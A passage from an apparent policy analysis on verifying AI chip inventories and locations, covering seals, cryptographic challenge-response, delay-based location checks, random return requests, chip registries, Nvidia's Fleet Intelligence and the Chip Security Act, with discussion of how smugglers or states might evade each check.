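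Seals can reduce that peak. The IAEA sometimes uses them to "freeze" material that inspectors haven't yet checked. An agency could send people with little training to seal the doors of every site at the same hour, then have a few experienced inspectors work through the sites over the following days. But technicians need to enter a working data centre to fix things, so the agency would have to send someone in with them or put cameras on the doors. An owner would tolerate that only for a limited time.

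Copying the IAEA's inspection limit for small sites would be a mistake in a chip treaty. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA may make no more than one routine inspection a year at sites with very small amounts of nuclear material. That spares small laboratories a burden, and the agency can accept it because a bomb needs more material than such a site is likely to hold. But a site with 64 H100s has enough computing power for a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run. If a chip treaty gave small sites the same relief, operators would have a reason to divide their chips until every site qualified.

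Servers will also move between sites for legitimate reasons. Inspectors need to account for them in transit, and count any server that has left one site and not reached the next as missing until it is found. The IAEA matches the shipments reported by one site against the receipts reported by another, and sends countries a statement of the results every six months. Six months is long enough to complete a covert training run, so inspectors would have to match chip shipments within days.

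Inspectors would not need to visit every site at the same time if they could read a reliable electronic identity from every chip. The identities of the chips in a borrowed server would reveal that it was registered to a different address.

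## Checks that follow each chip instead of each site

If every chip could prove its identity over a network, inspectors could count chips without visiting every building that held them. That would remove much of the difficulty that small sites create for inspectors. But current methods give only a chip's rough location, not the building it is in, and they don't work when the chip is switched off.

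### Serial numbers and secret keys

A serial number is weak evidence because anyone who has read it can put it on another machine, as people allegedly did with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

A cryptographic check is much harder to fake. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that is different in every chip and is meant never to leave it. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply. The computer checks the reply with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has on record. Each challenge is new, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. A dummy server has no key, so it can't reply.

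A skilled attacker might still cheat by extracting the key from a chip and putting it in a cheap computer, which would then answer in the chip's place. Or a dummy beside the inspector could pass the challenge over a network to the real server in another city and return its genuine reply. The inspector can prevent this relay by unplugging the machine from the network, or detect it by timing the reply.

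### Timing the reply

Timing can also show roughly where a chip is when no inspector is present. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method, delay-based location verification, as highly effective and, unlike an inspection, not invasive. It has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and records the matching public key.
2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and starts a timer.
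3. The chip computes its reply and sends it back.
4. The landmark server stops the timer and checks that the right chip replied.
5. The server works out how far away the chip could be.

The last step depends on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 150 kilometres × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland unless someone has extracted its key.

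In practice, replies are slower than this limit because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute. These delays make the chip look further away than it is. A server could allow for normal internet delays to get a tighter estimate, but then someone with a fast private cable could make a distant chip look close. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a known weakness. They also note that an evader can send traffic by a roundabout route, which makes the reply too slow to rule out any location. They suggest requiring each chip to be registered at a particular place, which would make an unusually slow reply suspicious, and putting many landmark servers near high-risk countries.

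Anyone who controls a landmark server can also falsify its measurements. This would be a particular problem under an international agreement, because a landmark close to a data centre is usually in the host state's territory. Landmarks across the border would be safer, but if the nearest one is 1,000 kilometres away, it can only show that the chip is within a radius of at least 1,000 kilometres.

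The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Spread over 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year, compared with about $31,000 for an H100. These figures don't include the cost of investigating suspicious replies. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

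### Telling nearby buildings apart

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is mostly what export control needs. It is a serious weakness in an agreement that limits training, because the checks could not tell a permitted site from a covert cluster in the next street.

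Someone could move eight servers from a declared site to a basement five kilometres away and connect them to the internet so that they keep responding to the location check. All 64 chips would pass the check while training a forbidden model. Inspectors would still need to visit sites to notice the gap in the racks or the fall in electricity use, and more sites would mean more travel.

Inspectors could put a landmark server inside every data hall. To confirm that a chip is within a kilometre, though, the server would have to account for the reply time to within about seven millionths of a second, including the time the chip spends computing. Someone would also have to make sure that a thief couldn't take the landmark along with the chips. A sealed box would be far cheaper than a resident inspector, but each of the 22,000 sites would need one.

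The identity check is more useful than the location check for preventing operators from borrowing servers to hide missing ones. In the earlier example, an operator hid the loss of 200 servers by moving the same two replacements between 100 sites. This fails if every chip's identity is checked, because borrowed servers can answer only with their own keys, which inspectors are already counting at another site. The number of sites hardly matters for this check. Challenging 100,000 chips every hour takes only 28 challenges a second, whereas one inspector would need 26 days to read the labels on their servers.

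### What silence would reveal

Location checks would have helped little while most of the smuggled chips were in transit. A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a landmark server while it is on a lorry or in a freight terminal or warehouse. The buyers in China could also have kept the chips offline afterwards. Nobody expected those chips to respond, so the lack of a response would not have alerted anyone.

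A deadline for switching on new chips would partly close this gap. Suppose the buyer had to connect every chip within 60 days of delivery or show it to an inspector. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would all have been overdue by about mid-July, a month before Super Micro's audit of Company-1. Auditors would then have known which serial numbers to ask for, and replicas could not have answered a challenge. The alarm would still have come weeks after the servers reached China, but it could have stopped later orders.

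The same test could settle most of the argument about Megaspeed. Nvidia would challenge all the chips Megaspeed had imported, and the company would have to produce any that didn't respond. Chips in storage would fail the test until their owner plugged them in.

Location checks would have worked best against the scheme that The Information described, in which smugglers allegedly dismantled data centres after inspectors had seen them running. Several thousand chips would have stopped responding within a short time, and inspectors who visited the next day might have found the racks half empty.

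A supervised site is similar. Its chips are installed, inspectors have a list of them, and each chip should respond to checks regularly. If someone disconnects eight servers, 64 chips stop responding within the hour, whether the site's chips are in one building or a hundred. Some of the unresponsive servers will only be under repair, so inspectors could require the operator to show them any server that hasn't responded for a week, which would leave a thief little time to train a model on stolen chips.

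### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald also propose making owners send chips in. An agency would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and ask for those chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier to make it harder to send them from a forbidden country. Staff would check the chips and return them. To limit disruption, the agency could lend the owner replacements from a reserve.

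This would be a strong test of a company that had sold most of its chips. If half of Company-1's chips had gone to China, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, five random requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. About 37% of Megaspeed's imports are unaccounted for, so ten requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those.

The method is much less practical against small-lot diversion. If 64 of 100,000 chips (eight servers) are missing, the agency has to request 4,573 chips to have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. It needs only 467 requests if 640 chips are missing, and 47 if about 6,400 are. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already swap out failed chips. But owners of 100,000 chips would normally replace only about 450 a year, a tenth of what a programme designed to detect the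 loss of 64 would require.

A thief who still has the chips could also pass the test. A covert cluster of 64 chips would receive about three of those 4,573 requests. If it were in the same city as the collection point, its operators could deliver those three chips on time and keep training with the other 61. Return requests therefore work against thieves who have sold the chips or moved them far away, but not against a government running them in another building nearby.

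Staff at the collection point would have to watch for replicas and for serial numbers moved from one chip to another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest training them to recognise both. Powering up each chip and sending it a challenge would be more reliable, but each office would then need a suitable server. CSET ranks "mail-in inspections", which appear to be much the same as checks at a collection point, below timed replies. It recommends combining timed replies with physical inspections to follow up leads.

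### Who keeps the registry

Both methods need a record of which chips exist and who should have them. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering resales abroad as well as direct exports. They warn that some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate. CSET would make one body responsible for each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times.

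A registry wouldn't have stopped Company-1, which was willing to be the owner on paper, but it would have made the lie easier to check, because every server would have had a named owner who could be asked to produce it. It could also have shown a sudden build-up of chips at a company with no data centre.

For an international agreement, the manufacturer's records could be more useful than the owner's, because they could reveal chips that a host state left out of its opening declaration. Nvidia should know how many chips it made and which key it put in each. Inspectors could compare that list with the declarations and ask about every chip that no country had claimed. Chips already smuggled to China would appear as a gap between the list and the declarations, although the list wouldn't show where they were. The method also depends on honest records from every manufacturer, including Chinese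 companies that make their own AI chips.

### Chips switched off under a halt

An agreement might require owners to stop using some of their chips. Those chips would not be expected to reply to checks, so a thief could remove a server of idle chips without the checks showing any change.

Owners could leave the machines on but idle. If an idle server draws two kilowatts, 12,500 of them would use about $17.5 million of electricity a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the highest estimate for the landmark servers. Switching them on for an hour each week instead would cost only about $100,000 a year in electricity. A thief could take servers just after a check, but would have at most a week before the next one was due.

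Seals would work without power. They suit idle chips better than working ones, because technicians have no reason to enter a room of unused machines. An inspector could seal the doors and leave them for months. But a simple seal doesn't send an alarm, so an inspector has to visit to find out whether someone has opened a door, and checking 100 sites takes many more visits than checking one.

Cameras can raise the alarm sooner. Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAEA's surveillance cameras, which sit inside containers that reveal tampering, and the cameras that UN inspectors controlled remotely at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, they suggest placing every camera in view of another, so that anyone who covers one is filmed doing it. They also describe a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded objects, so an attacker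 would have to fool both.

These systems should work especially well in a room where nothing is supposed to move. But each small site would need its own set, and the IAEA's type of camera is not available commercially.

Storing idle chips in one place would probably be simpler. They don't need the power and cooling of a data centre, and 12,500 servers would fill only about 63 shipping containers, each holding 200 servers that weigh 26 tonnes before packaging. Guards could watch that many containers in one warehouse. Moving the servers there would expose them to theft on the road, but beyond that risk there is little reason to keep idle chips at many sites.

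### Nvidia's location software

Avellar and Grunewald cite only one test of delay-based verification, a "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia H100s. The prototype worked, but that is not evidence that the method can resist a determined attacker.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

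On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date. The requirement would presumably apply to Megaspeed, and it is a real change because customers could previously choose not to use the software.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 chips would supply only about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia also describes the software as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, but in the worst smuggling cases, the customer was allegedly part of the scheme. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmark servers. This would also avoid relying on a manufacturer to report problems with its own sales.

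### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, could make checks on exported chips compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Neither chamber appears to have held a separate floor vote on it since, but congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee the same day that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The Act was not yet law on 4 December.

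The bill would allow weaker checks than timed replies. The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose timed replies or only "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for each visit. The objection is sound, since Company-1 allegedly passed an audit of this general kind with a warehouse full of replicas.

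The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. It wouldn't create the registry of chips in American data centres that an international agreement would need.

### How soon secure versions could be ready

Avellar and Grunewald include timed replies among methods that could be in use within about a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives reportedly told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, in private that "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review). Foster said they never put it in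 writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

That argument is about whether basic tracking is possible at all. Scher and colleagues address a harder problem, which is secure remote monitoring that governments can rely on when another government owns the chips. They allow two to five years to develop it, plus the time to build or refit chips. Avellar and Grunewald accept that their methods can be evaded and think they are worth using if they make evasion more expensive, so both timetables could be right.

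Extracting a key from each chip may be too expensive for a smuggler handling thousands of them, but a state that wants 64 chips has to do it only 64 times and may have its own chip laboratories. Tamper-resistant hardware is therefore most needed against small-lot diversion by states. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, that hardware would not be ready by the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline.
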